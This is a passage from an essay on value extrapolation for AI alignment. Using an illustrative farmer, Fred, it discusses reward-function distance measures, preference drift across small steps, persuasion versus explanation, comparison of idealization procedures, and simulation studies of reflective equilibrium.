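Fred may also have ties or circles in his preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a version of tau to measure how well an AI's reward function, its numerical goal, fits a person's preferences among courses of behavior. It works even when the person has ranked only some of the options. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

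τ_b = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀)),

where *P* and *Q* count the pairs in agreement and disagreement, and *X*₀ and *Y*₀ count pairs tied on one side only. Since the formula needs only pairs, it can also handle Fred's circular preferences about keeping, selling and leasing the orchard. The persuasive procedure reverses one of the three, so τ_b is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

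Designers can measure difficulty of explanation by explaining each step of the extrapolation to the present person and recording the share of steps that person accepts. If Fred accepts 9 of 12 steps, the share is 75 percent. Designers should also record which steps he rejects, because the steps after a rejected one may depend on it. The share changes with how finely designers divide the extrapolation, so someone who wanted a good score could split one objectionable step into ten small ones.

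To assess firmness, they can estimate the chance that every step is sound. If there are twenty steps, each 95 percent likely to be sound, and their errors are independent, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. For it to reach 90 percent, each step would need to be about 99.5 percent likely to be sound. If the errors are not independent, the chance at 95 percent per step could be anywhere from 0 percent, when the steps' errors all fall in different runs, to 95 percent, when they all fall in the same runs.

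### Comparing reward functions

An AI might represent Fred's wishes as a reward function, which gives a number to each move from one state of the world to another. The function ranks policies (rules for choosing actions) by their expected total reward. Comparing two reward functions number by number is a poor way to tell whether they rank policies alike. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers but not the ranking. A function with very small rewards is numerically close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

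Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures that avoids both problems. It works in three steps:

1. Put each function into a standard form, removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. One such difference is a bonus for entering a promising state that the agent pays back on leaving it.
2. Divide by the function's overall size, so that multiplying all rewards by 100 makes no difference.
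3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. It also limits how much can go wrong. Let *R*₁ represent today's Fred and *R*₂ idealized Fred, and let *J*₁(π) be the total reward that today's Fred expects from policy π. If idealized Fred likes π₂ at least as much as π₁, then

*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

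for some constant *U*. The left side is what today's Fred would lose, by his own values, if the AI switched from π₁ to π₂. Skalse and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, under which a large distance guarantees that some switch of this kind really is costly. Any two measures with both guarantees agree up to constant factors.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. In a simulated robot-arm task, it ranked four altered reward functions by distance from the original in the expected order. But it estimated a distance of about 0.9 for one whose true distance was 0, so the ranking was more reliable than the estimated distances.

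Newer work has added to STARC without replacing it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still builds on it, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the result that any measure with the same two guarantees must be equivalent to STARC. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that STARC is slow in large environments because it has to estimate the long-run value of states. Their alternative, SRRD, avoids this estimate, which makes it a practical substitute where STARC is too slow. It also works better than EPIC or DARD when data cover only a few of the possible moves.

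STARC would be harder to use on Fred than on a robot arm. The two reward functions it compares must cover the same states and actions, but idealized Fred may care about distinctions that today's Fred has no concept of. Also, if Fred's preferences are circular, no reward function fits them all.

### Small approved steps

Stuart Armstrong's post *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* describes how a person could improve himself into someone he would reject. Armstrong 1 wants to value other humans more. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic toward humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to favor humans over animals and extends equal concern to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too vague a boundary and includes all living things. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life vague too, because of cases like viruses, so he decides to value everything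 worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 decides that anything can be beautiful to the right beholder and values everything. Armstrong 7 is appalled that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and concludes that he should destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He argues that you might trust the person you want to be to do the right things, but not to want to be the right person several levels later. He doesn't favor the last set of values just because it developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept any values. He answers the objection that he would have chosen every step by saying that he must change the path now that he knows where it leads.

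Such a chain can stay within a limit on the size of each step and still completely reverse the original ranking. For example, swapping two adjacent items at a time can turn the ranking A, B, C, D into D, C, B, A in six swaps. Each swap changes the order of only one of the six pairs, so Kendall's τ between consecutive rankings is always 0.67, but τ between the first and last rankings is −1.

Yudkowsky's procedure also works in rounds, and he says to keep track of "the increasing distance". That means comparing each new self with the original to measure distance in content, and multiplying the risks of every step, including detours, to assess firmness. The detours count because a chain of selves can move far from the original and end up near it again by luck.

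In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose similar limits for AI systems that influence what their users want. They compare a person's preferences under the AI with those they would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. One limit caps the gap between the two at every moment, and another caps the sum of the gaps over time. They describe the first as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, so it would eventually stop even a very slow drift.

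One reader of Armstrong's post suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and the extrapolated version. That limit would rule out Armstrong 7, but like the share of accepted steps, it depends on what counts as one step. Other readers disagreed about which step should be the first one forbidden. Some chose the first step, arguing that "more altruism" is too vague an aim, and another chose the last, arguing that the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them.

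As extrapolated preferences move further from actual ones, people can also disagree more. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Armstrong observes that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may behave much alike in everyday life. Their ideologies show more in how they vote, and most in how they would redesign the universe, since one person's paradise may be hell for another. He suggests finding what people's present wishes have in common before extrapolating.

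### Cheesecake and the weight of a distant no

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our far-future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't comprehend. Yudkowsky says this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not be a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake. Distance should therefore weaken requests to act much faster than warnings against acting. He gives no rate, but if each unit of distance cut the weight of a request by half and the weight of a warning by 10 percent, then after five units the request would keep about 3 percent of its weight and the warning about 59 percent.

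Yudkowsky justifies this by how much each demand narrows the future. A warning against one narrow outcome leaves nearly everything else open, so a mistaken warning usually does little harm. Steering humankind into one narrow outcome rules out all others, and if the reasons are incomprehensible, nobody alive today can check whether they are good. Yudkowsky can imagine handing the world to a volition he doesn't understand, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so.

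We can't tell from the wording of a wish which rule applies. "Don't keep the orchard" sounds like a warning, but it is a request to sell if selling is Fred's only alternative. A prohibition that rules out almost every option should meet the stricter standard for requests. When doing nothing is dangerous, as when someone needs medicine, heeding a mistaken "stop" can be the more harmful error.

### An error every procedure makes

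Suppose the designers build ten procedures that differ in many ways but all choose arguments by how far they move Fred. All ten lead him to give up his belief about promises to the dead. Their results agree, so comparing them with one another can't reveal the shared error. But every result is equally far from what Fred thinks today, with τ at 0. Distance can register the error because it compares the results with Fred's actual preferences, which none of the procedures produced.

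Distance can reveal only errors that move Fred's extrapolated preferences away from his actual ones. If he is mistaken today and none of the ten procedures shows him the fact that would correct him, the result stays close to his present view and the distance is small. A large distance also doesn't show whether Fred has gone wrong or learned something.

### America in 1800 and America in 2000

Moral progress creates distance too. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but others would be horrified that federal law had decided for every state whether Black people were people. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He considers it guaranteed that something in a good future will horrify us, because things will have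 improved.

Armstrong's rule of changing the path once he sees where it leads would have served those abolitionists badly, because they would have looked at the marriages of 2000 and reconsidered their opposition to slavery. One reader of his post gave the similar example of an eighteenth-century man who refuses to grant Black people rights because the same reasons would give rights to women. The reader thought the starting person should have no vote on the result before going through the arguments.

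People in 2000 approve of how values have changed since 1800, but those changes also shaped them, so their approval alone can't show that the distance between their values and those of 1800 reflects progress. They need reasons that don't depend on their approval, such as the testimony of enslaved people in 1800.

Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding which present preferences deserve protection. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. A reader's reply to *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* describes an extremely cautious AI that acts only on what a group's current and extrapolated minds have in common. In 1800, such an AI would not have acted against slavery on behalf of anyone who still supported it.

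### When persuasion passes for explanation

It might be possible to tell growth from error by explaining the extrapolated preferences to the present person and seeing whether they agree. An abolitionist who opposed interracial marriage might come to accept it if someone took him through the reasons one at a time. Armstrong 1 would presumably not agree to destroy all life for the sake of rocks, however carefully Armstrong 7 explained why.

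A reader of Armstrong's post proposed this test, a simulated argument between the first self and the last. The last self's values would count only if it convinced the first. Another reader asked whether being convinced by hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation would count. The proposer then ruled out any method that the other side would consider unfair if it had all the facts. One objection was that someone must decide which facts are morally relevant, and an AI that could do that reliably would hardly need CEV. The commenters ended up considering a text channel that carries only if-then statements with probabilities attached. Hypnotizing someone that way would probably be hard, but convincing a racist that racism is wrong might be hard too. The proposer was willing to accept that some racists' extrapolated wishes would remain racist.

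Yudkowsky's scale has a similar weakness at medium distance, where a wish qualifies if it would seem obvious in retrospect after extended education and argument. The education shapes the person who judges the wish, so sufficiently effective persuasion will make almost any wish qualify. At short distance, the brief explanation has less chance to change the person judging it, but a short limit would also exclude much of what people might learn.

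Designers could test the explainer by having it argue for the opposite conclusion too. Suppose it persuades Fred to accept selling the orchard in 90 percent of trials and, starting from the same Fred each time, persuades him to accept keeping it in 85 percent. His agreement then mainly shows that the explainer is persuasive. If the figures were 90 and 20 percent, his agreement to sell would be better evidence, though the difference might still arise because the stories in favor of selling are more moving.

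Fred could also judge the rule for choosing arguments before any of the stories affect him. If the rule were more technical, he might have to rely on an expert or learn enough to judge it, and the teaching could influence his answer.

### Measuring the distance to idealized Fred

In the orchard case, the designers can easily tell today's Fred that, after extrapolation, he would stop feeling bound by his promise and sell the orchard to help his sister. He understands this at once but doesn't agree, so the wish to sell is beyond short distance on Yudkowsky's scale.

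Suppose the procedure took 20 rounds, each with one story. Fred reads the stories and accepts 18 as true and worth hearing. That looks reassuring because the fault lies in how the stories were selected, which he can't see by judging each one separately. The designers would have to show him the whole list and ask what was missing.

Their estimate of firmness can mislead them in the same way. The 36 percent chance that the chain is sound assumes that the twenty stories carry separate risks of 5 percent each, but one rule chose them all. If there is a 30 percent chance that this rule favors persuasion over information, the chain is at most 70 percent likely to be sound, and checking more stories for accuracy won't raise that limit.

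The change in Fred's ranking is more informative. The persuasive procedure made him drop his belief in 98 of 100 runs, and the fair one in 45. If the designers thought they were equally likely to have built either procedure, a run in which he drops the belief should make them about 69 percent confident that they had built the persuasive one. That gives them a reason to look again, although they would have the same reason after nearly half of the fair runs.

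While they look, the AI should not sell the orchard on idealized Fred's advice, because a sale may be impossible to undo. It could still heed his warning against signing a thirty-year lease, since waiting a few months would probably do Fred little harm.

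## Comparing different idealization procedures

Fred's designers can look for mistakes in their idealization procedure by building another one and extrapolating him again. Yudkowsky suggests a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Different initial dynamics might settle into different end points, so the AI could survey the "space" of initial dynamics and the final procedures they turn into, looking for one that is obviously best. It would judge them by predicting what "humane" philosophers would think of that space, where "humane" describes the people we wish we were.

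Those philosophers are also extrapolated people, and the procedure that produces them may share the faults of the procedures they are judging. If a procedure can lead Fred to adopt its built-in standard for good arguments, it could do the same to a panel of philosophers. The survey can still eliminate a procedure that, in Lewis's terms, recommends a rival, meaning that its idealized people compare the alternatives and prefer another one. Designers can drop that procedure without first agreeing on what makes a procedure good. But if the idealized people from every remaining procedure prefer their own, the survey can't choose among them.

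Yudkowsky would accept such a list as long as every end point on it is a good place to live. Even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the whole future, so he asks only that the programmers do their best and don't favor themselves. But he wants a starting point that leaves other options open. An AI that extrapolates humankind together could later switch to extrapolating each person separately, if people turn out to want that. He sees no way to make the opposite switch, because separate extrapolations could not rewrite the rules for how people interact.

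A self-ratifying error can also produce a stable end point, so designers need to know why two end points differ before they treat the difference as harmless. They can't test every variant of a procedure, because ten design decisions with two options each give 1,024 variants, and running each one 100 times would take 102,400 extrapolations. In practice, designers would compare a few variants chosen to test particular worries.

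### Setting up a comparison

Variants A and B must start from the same model of Fred and answer the same questions, which the designers should write down before the first run. "Should Fred sell the orchard?" is too loose, because one idealized Fred might answer for himself and another for the Fred of today. "Would you want today's Fred to sell the orchard this year if his sister's family needed the money?" is less ambiguous.

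The designers then choose what to vary. If A and B differ in a single idealizing operation, that operation caused any disagreement between them.

Each variant needs many runs, because chance alone can make their results differ. If idealized Fred accepts some claim half the time under both variants, then with ten runs of each, the two results will differ by 20 percentage points or more about half the time. With 100 runs of each, a gap that large will appear less than 1 percent of the time. Designers can often reduce the noise further by giving both variants the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

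The results also need a common form, since one variant may produce a ranking and another a long essay. Designers could turn both into answers of "yes", "no" or "undecided" on a fixed list of claims, but they have to watch for words that come to mean different things in different variants. One idealized Fred may call a promise "binding" and mean that he must keep it, while another means only that he should feel sorry when he breaks it. Asking what Fred would do in a described situation avoids some of this confusion.

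A few answers won't fit any list. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny, flowing, mirror-like machines that compute something for which today's Carlsmith has no concept. His larger self says it is "kind of like happiness" and mentions abstract jazz. If two such minds could answer only yes or no, designers could easily miss whether the minds wanted the same thing. The permitted answers should include "can't be put in today's terms".

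Once the designers have found a disagreement between procedures A and B, they can find its source by starting with A and replacing its operations with B's, one at a time, until the answer changes. This can mislead if two operations matter only in combination. If the procedures differ in three operations, running all eight combinations is safer.

### What to vary

The order of operations matters because each operation changes the person the next one works on. Suppose Fred wishes he were less easily swayed by sad stories. If the procedure first makes him more the person he wishes he were, he will hear the stories with some resistance. If it adds knowledge first, the stories may change his mind about promises and also convince him that being moved is a way of learning. He would then no longer wish to be harder to sway, so making him more the person he wishes he were would not give him that resistance.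 Yudkowsky specifies part of the order by having his procedure determine which desires Fred wants it to count before it determines the AI that Fred's volition would want.

Philosophers have found a related problem in theories that define a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want, either for themselves or, as an "ideal adviser", for their ordinary self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarizes an objection from David Sobel and Connie Rosati. A fully informed person would have to know what every life open to them is like from the inside. Comparing those lives would require occupying conflicting points of view at once, which nobody can do.

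If the adviser instead lives the lives one after another, earlier lives will change how the adviser experiences later ones. A person who has spent forty years as a monk will not experience a career in politics as a newcomer would, and the reverse order would distort the experience of monastic life. Sobel considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the adviser now judges each life from a standpoint that all the others have shaped.

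*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the writer gwern, replies that the argument requires a judge who never errs. No moral theory could meet that demand, since one can always invent a case in which its follower errs. If the adviser may sometimes be wrong, the objection is much weaker. This reply is fair if the goal is a usable adviser, but order effects are still a source of error that designers should measure. Ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, but ten well-chosen orders are enough to put each life in each position once.

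In an experiment with real incentives, *First Impressions Matter* found that consumers more often follow financial advisers who give good advice before bad. An adviser could manipulate clients' opinions this way, depending on the difficulty and order of the topics. Fred could come to trust an idealization procedure in the same way if it started with things he already knows to be true. Reversing the order would show how much of his later agreement depended on that trust.

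Designers can also vary how they present information. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) examines the philosopher Richard Brandt's proposal that a good thing is one that a person would still desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this procedure, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of information that would have a specific effect on his desires, drawing on the science of the day, other public evidence and the principles of logic. Brandt calls this reflection "value-free".

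A programmer carrying out these instructions would have to decide how to present the facts to Fred, and how often. A film, a table of figures and a neighbor's account can all convey the same fact about a ruined family, but they may affect him differently. If he changes his mind after hearing the account ten times but not after hearing it twice, the result depends on the number of repetitions, and the programmer can't determine the right number from the facts in the account.

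It also matters whether people are extrapolated alone or together. Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating people alone, partly because other people help to make us nicer. He gives the example of a six-month-old, whose mind contains no plan to become an adult because that idea comes from genes and parents. Extrapolated alone, the infant might grow into a "super-infant" with no wish for what adults would call rescue. Extrapolating people together would probably give a different answer, but designers would have to decide who takes part and what influence they have. Yudkowsky thinks the extrapolated people might leave out some social forces, such as the pull of the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

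The last choice is when to stop extrapolating. Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as an idealized version of inserting knowledge into your mind, having you think for a year, and seeing what you believe after growing up for fifty years. Designers could record Fred's answer at each of these points. Carlsmith finds that any fixed limit raises the question of why it shouldn't be larger. If ten copies of him could think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies for a billion years? He compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

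With further idealization, the idealized person may stop being a suitable judge. Shemmer describes an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving complicated theorems. The informed self's wish for harder theorems seems to have little to do with a good life for the laborer. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, prefers a standard that requires people to have accurate but not complete information. How much they need may depend on the person and the choice. On that view, it would be reasonable to stop early for the diamond and later for the orchard, and designers should compare variants separately for each question.

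### Variation within and between procedures

Suppose idealized Fred endorses a claim in 90 percent of A's runs and 10 percent of B's. Let *Y* be 1 if he endorses the claim in a given run and 0 if he doesn't, and let *V* be the variant. The method that separated disagreement among people from uncertainty about them works here too:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *V*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *V*]).

The first term on the right is the average variance within a variant, and the second is the variance between the variants' averages. If each variant supplies half the runs, Fred endorses the claim half the time overall, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variance within B is the same. The variants' averages are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 away from the overall average, so the variance between them is 0.4² = 0.16. The two terms add up to 0.25.

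For a yes-or-no claim, the spread *S* is twice the variance. An AI that ran only A would find a spread of 0.18 and might decide this was low enough to act on. An AI that ran only B would find the same spread and might do the opposite. Pooling the runs from A and B gives a spread of 0.50, the highest possible for two outcomes. Yudkowsky's rule of leaving options open where people are unpredictable makes sense here too, although this unpredictability comes from a choice the designers made.

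If Fred endorsed the claim half the time under both A and B, the total variance would also be 0.25, but all of it would lie within the variants. Replacing A with B would then neither change how often he endorses the claim nor make him more predictable. At the other extreme, Fred might always endorse the claim under A and never under B. Each variant would then have no spread, and designers who had built only one of them would see Fred give the same answer every time.

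The variance between variants depends on which ones the designers include. If they add nine near-copies of A, each with a rate of 90 percent, the variance falls from 0.16 to about 0.05, even though A and B disagree as much as before. Designers should therefore report each variant's rate along with the variance, and explain why they chose those variants.

### What a disagreement could mean

One variant may contain an error. Perhaps A used an old land register and told Fred that his father never owned the orchard, so the promise was about somebody else's trees. Designers would trace the error to the register by replacing A's operations one at a time. Both idealized Freds would presumably agree that the old register was out of date once they saw the current one. Factual mistakes like this are the easiest to settle because the variants share a standard for judging them.

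The variants may also give different results because their idealized people are asked different questions. Shemmer discusses a fully informed person who has tasted many good wines and developed a fine palate. He wants expensive wine for himself, but he knows that his ordinary self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Suppose A's idealized Fred is asked what he wants for himself, and B's is asked what he wants for today's Fred. The first may say yes to the wine and the second no without disagreeing about anything. Peter Railton's theory of a person's good uses the question about the ordinary self. According to Fumagalli, even leading critics of such theories consider this an improvement. Designers can test for this mismatch by putting both questions to both idealized Freds.

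Or Fred's values may leave the question open. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion when his information makes converting reasonable but doesn't require it. Under A, Fred might meet impressive believers early and convert, and under B he might not. This could happen without either version of Fred reasoning badly. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* takes a similar view of informed selves who recommend different lives. The commenter holds that the two lives may be incomparable, and that a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank them, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to settle every borderline case.

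A question that Fred's values leave open may not produce a large spread within each variant. If A always introduces Fred to the same believers on the first morning, for example, he may convert in every run. A's design has then settled the question, and only a comparison with another variant will reveal this.

It is hard to show that a question is open. Designers can word the questions carefully to rule out a mismatch between them, and they can check the facts. If they still find no error, the question may be open, or they may have missed something. They can gather more evidence by changing details that nobody thinks should matter, such as whether Fred hears the believers in the morning or the afternoon. If his answer flips, that suggests his values don't settle the question. But he might have a settled answer that he fails to reach when he is tired.

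Shemmer holds that when the information permits the informed self's choice without requiring it, the informed self can't justifiably want the ordinary self to do something the ordinary self would find unreasonable. The informed Fred may keep his new faith, but he shouldn't press it on the ordinary Fred, who has no reason to share it. Shemmer also suggests that good advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the ordinary self has good reason to trust. An AI could follow this rule without knowing whether the conversion was a mistake.

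### If no procedure is privileged

If a question has one right answer, two variants that answer it differently can't both be right. Carlsmith doubts that there is always one right answer. If what is valuable for a person depends on an idealization procedure, something has to select the procedure. He considers whether the facts about the world, the person's present attitudes, or the idealized person's attitudes could select it.

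Full information is the best candidate for a procedure determined by the facts alone, since a person who knew everything would have nothing left to learn. But the values that person ends up with may still depend on the order in which they learned things. Facts also don't settle how to weigh a principle against an intuition, or a desire against the wish to be rid of it. Carlsmith argues that if you can't work out what to want for its own sake from what you know now, you couldn't do so from complete knowledge either. One could borrow standards such as simplicity from science, where simple theories may often be true, but that is a reason to favor simplicity only where there is an independent truth to find.

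A person's present attitudes don't reliably select a procedure either. Bob's idea of how to work out his values may vary with the weather, his breakfast and the books he has happened to read, and so may his view of which idea is most representative. The idealized person's approval also can't select a procedure, because self-ratification is so easy to achieve. A parliament of a person's possible selves wouldn't avoid the problem, because somebody would have to choose its voting rules. Economists who study informed preferences face a similar complaint. Fumagalli quotes two critics who call the notion of complete information "inescapably normative".

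Some of this has a good reply, since many useful concepts are vague and Carlsmith allows that the procedures may overlap a great deal. Hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can treat those as mistakes without deciding which self is authoritative. So even if no procedure is privileged, some are much worse than others from a person's current perspective.

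If Carlsmith is right, it is less clear what counts as an "error". *Against utilitarianism* quotes a comparison by the philosopher David Enoch. We keep a watch's batteries charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a weak battery could make the reading wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would lose that reason to look after the batteries. Likewise, if a procedure's output makes something valuable for Fred, a disagreement between A and B can't show that either is wrong about his true values.

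People who accept the view Carlsmith examines therefore can't use an independent moral truth as a standard of error. His argument doesn't refute those who believe in such a truth. They can say that the best procedure is whichever one most reliably finds it, though they would still need a way to recognize that procedure.

The designers' intentions can still serve as a standard because they don't depend on any truth about value. In the same way, the owner of Enoch's peculiar watch could still complain that it wasn't the watch he ordered.

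Fred's present values can still serve as a standard, except where he is torn about procedure or has never thought about it.

Designers can conclude from a disagreement between two variants that one is wrong only if their standard is definite enough to exclude one of the answers. The standard "add knowledge", for example, might exclude a procedure built on persuasion but allow both a year and fifty years of thought, even if the two lead to opposite answers.

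### Choosing Fred's arguments a different way

In the orchard case, procedure A is the original, which chooses whatever will shift Fred's opinions most. The designers build a variant, B, that draws items at random from the same store. Everything else stays the same, including the 20 rounds and the wording of each item.

As before, Fred gives up his belief about promises in 98 of 100 runs under A, but he does so in only 45 of 100 under B. The gap of 53 points, with a margin of about 10 points either way, is too large to be luck. The total variance is about 0.20, of which about 0.07 lies between the variants and 0.13 within them, because B leaves Fred nearly undecided. Designers who waited for the variance between variants to exceed the variance within them would miss the problem. The pooled spread is more useful because, at about 0.41 compared with 0.04 for A alone, it could be enough to make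 the AI stop.

B differs from A only in how it chooses items, but that choice also changes how many vivid stories Fred hears. To separate the two effects, the designers take the items each variant chose and retell them as plain summaries. Suppose Fred gives up his belief this often:

| How the variant chose the items | Original wording | Plain summaries |
|---|---|---|
| By how far they would move Fred | 98% | 60% |
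| At random | 45% | 40% |

Choosing items by their effect adds 53 points with the original wording but only 20 with plain summaries. So 33 of the 53 points depend on combining A's choice of stories with their vivid wording.

The designers have traced the disagreement but still don't know which variant is wrong. A defender of A could appeal to Brandt, who wanted people to picture the facts vividly and to concentrate on those that would affect their desires. A plain sentence about a family losing its farm leaves out what the loss is like, which Fred may never have known. Information that changes your mind is often what you were missing, as when Fred learns which box contains the diamond.

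B isn't a neutral standard for judging A, even though it ignores persuasive effect. It draws at random from the store, so its selection reflects whatever people happened to write about. If three quarters of the items are arguments against promises to the dead, most of what Fred hears will be too. A third variant that drew equally from both sides might bring the figure down to 30 percent. B may also waste rounds on things Fred already knows and miss the argument he most needs.

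The idealized Freds can't settle it either. The one from A still equates being moved with learning, so he thinks most of B was a waste of time. The one from B probably hasn't picked up this belief and might well object to A's method of choosing stories.

The designers can still reject A because it adds persuasion where they intended to add knowledge. They could have noticed this by reading A's rule, without running B. Running B led them to the rule and showed how much it mattered, since Fred would have kept his belief in about half the runs under a different rule. But A and B draw on the same store of arguments, so if an important one is missing, neither idealized Fred will hear it.

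## Experiments on whether reflection converges

The percentages in Fred's story are made up, because nobody is known to have run a value extrapolation of the kind CEV describes. That would take a working model of how a person changes over years of learning, and CEV would need one for all of humankind. Researchers have run much simpler reflective processes, in which a program tidies up a list of beliefs or a language model revises its own instructions. We can't learn from these experiments whether Fred would keep the orchard, but they do measure how often reflection that starts in different places ends in the same one, and some show what else can produce that result.

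### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often work out what they think by repeatedly revising their judgments about particular cases and their general principles to fit each other. They call the end state reflective equilibrium. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned this loose description into a program.

The program works on a fixed list of sentences about one topic and the arguments that connect them. The sentences a person accepts are their commitments. People can leave a question open, and their commitments may contradict each other in ways they can see only by working through an argument. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list.

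Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example based on trolley cases, thought experiments in which saving several people costs one person's life. It has four sentences:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person, who would then be executed, to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
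3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

The fourth sentence implies the first and third and rules out the second. Someone starts out accepting the first three, with no view on the fourth. The program gives every combination of commitments and theory a score,

*Z* = α_A × *A* + α_S × *S* + α_F × *F*,

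where the three weights add up to 1. Each of *A*, *S* and *F* equals 1 − *x*², with a different *x* for each:

- *A*, for "account", measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Here *x* is a penalty divided by the number of sentences. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence on which the theory takes a side and the person doesn't.
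- *S*, for "systematicity", rewards theories that do a lot with a little. Here *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory settles.
- *F*, for "faithfulness", measures loyalty to the starting point. Here *x* is the share of sentences on which the person has dropped or reversed an initial commitment.

Freivogel's weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The program first looks for the best theory and picks the fourth sentence alone, because that principle settles all four questions and agrees with two of the three commitments. It then looks for the commitments that best suit this theory. The person comes to accept the fourth sentence and reverses their view of the second, so they now think the bystander must not turn the trolley. Another round changes nothing, and the process stops with a score of 0.99. Keeping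 all three original judgments would have required three principles and scored 0.91.

With other weights, the person would have kept the original view of the bystander. If systematicity has a weight of 0.05 and faithfulness has a weight of 0.40, the same formulas give 0.988 for keeping all three judgments and 0.975 for the single principle.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step lowers the score, *Z*, and that the process always stops. But *Z* measures progress by the same standard that guides the process, and *Z* does not depend on whether turning the trolley is right. Idealized Fred similarly judges the choice of arguments by a standard he got from those arguments.

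In another example from the same paper, two contradictory principles each explain part of a person's commitments equally well. The program breaks the tie at random, so even the same person may come out of reflection with either principle. Replacing just one initial commitment with its opposite is enough to break the tie.

### Many starting points, few outcomes

Freivogel ran the model on a large scale to see how far reflection narrows disagreement. The first experiment used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences without any content, and two random starting points for each set. Of these 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, a state with the highest possible score whose theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Freivogel analyzed only these, on the grounds that critics can't blame the method for reflection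 that fell short of the method's standard.

Of the 13,621, 10,440 had a single outcome, or 77 percent. That is 40 percent of all the set-ups. There were also 2,444 pairs in which both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and 648 of those pairs, or 27 percent, reached the same one. Luck would probably produce far fewer matches. A second experiment, also with seven sentences, typically found 22 possible outcomes, and if those were equally likely, two people would agree about 5 percent of the time. (Some outcomes attract more starting points than others, so the true figure for luck is higher.)

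Freivogel also counted compatible pairs, meaning two sets of commitments that one person could hold together without contradiction. Their share of all pairs rose from 7 percent before reflection to 31 percent after. Some of that rise may have little to do with people drawing closer. A pair counts as incompatible whenever either set contradicts itself. Random starting sets often do this and full equilibria never do, so the count can rise because each person clears up their own muddle. Two people may also be compatible only because their commitments cover different questions. Of the pairs that began compatible, 17 percent ended up incompatible, because each person found a neat theory that the other's theory contradicted.

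In the second experiment, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In a typical set, 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, with only 22 different outcomes among them. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some outcome and so did its negation, so two people could follow the method perfectly and reach opposite conclusions about any claim. This doesn't trouble Freivogel, because people who found that they disagreed so sharply would have a reason to reopen the question, though the model doesn't include that step. A single starting point produced the full range of answers in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

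How much agreement the model produces depends on the weights:

| Account / systematicity / faithfulness | Pairs with the same outcome | Compatible pairs, before and after | Typical number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

Freivogel attributes much of the agreement to systematicity, because requiring neat theories leaves fewer to choose from. Designers could therefore increase convergence by giving neatness more weight, even if the truth about the topic is not neat.

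The experiments vary the starting beliefs, the random choices and, through the weights, the procedure itself. They can't measure correctness independently of the score, because their sentences have no content and so are neither true nor false.

### Same intuitions, different conclusions

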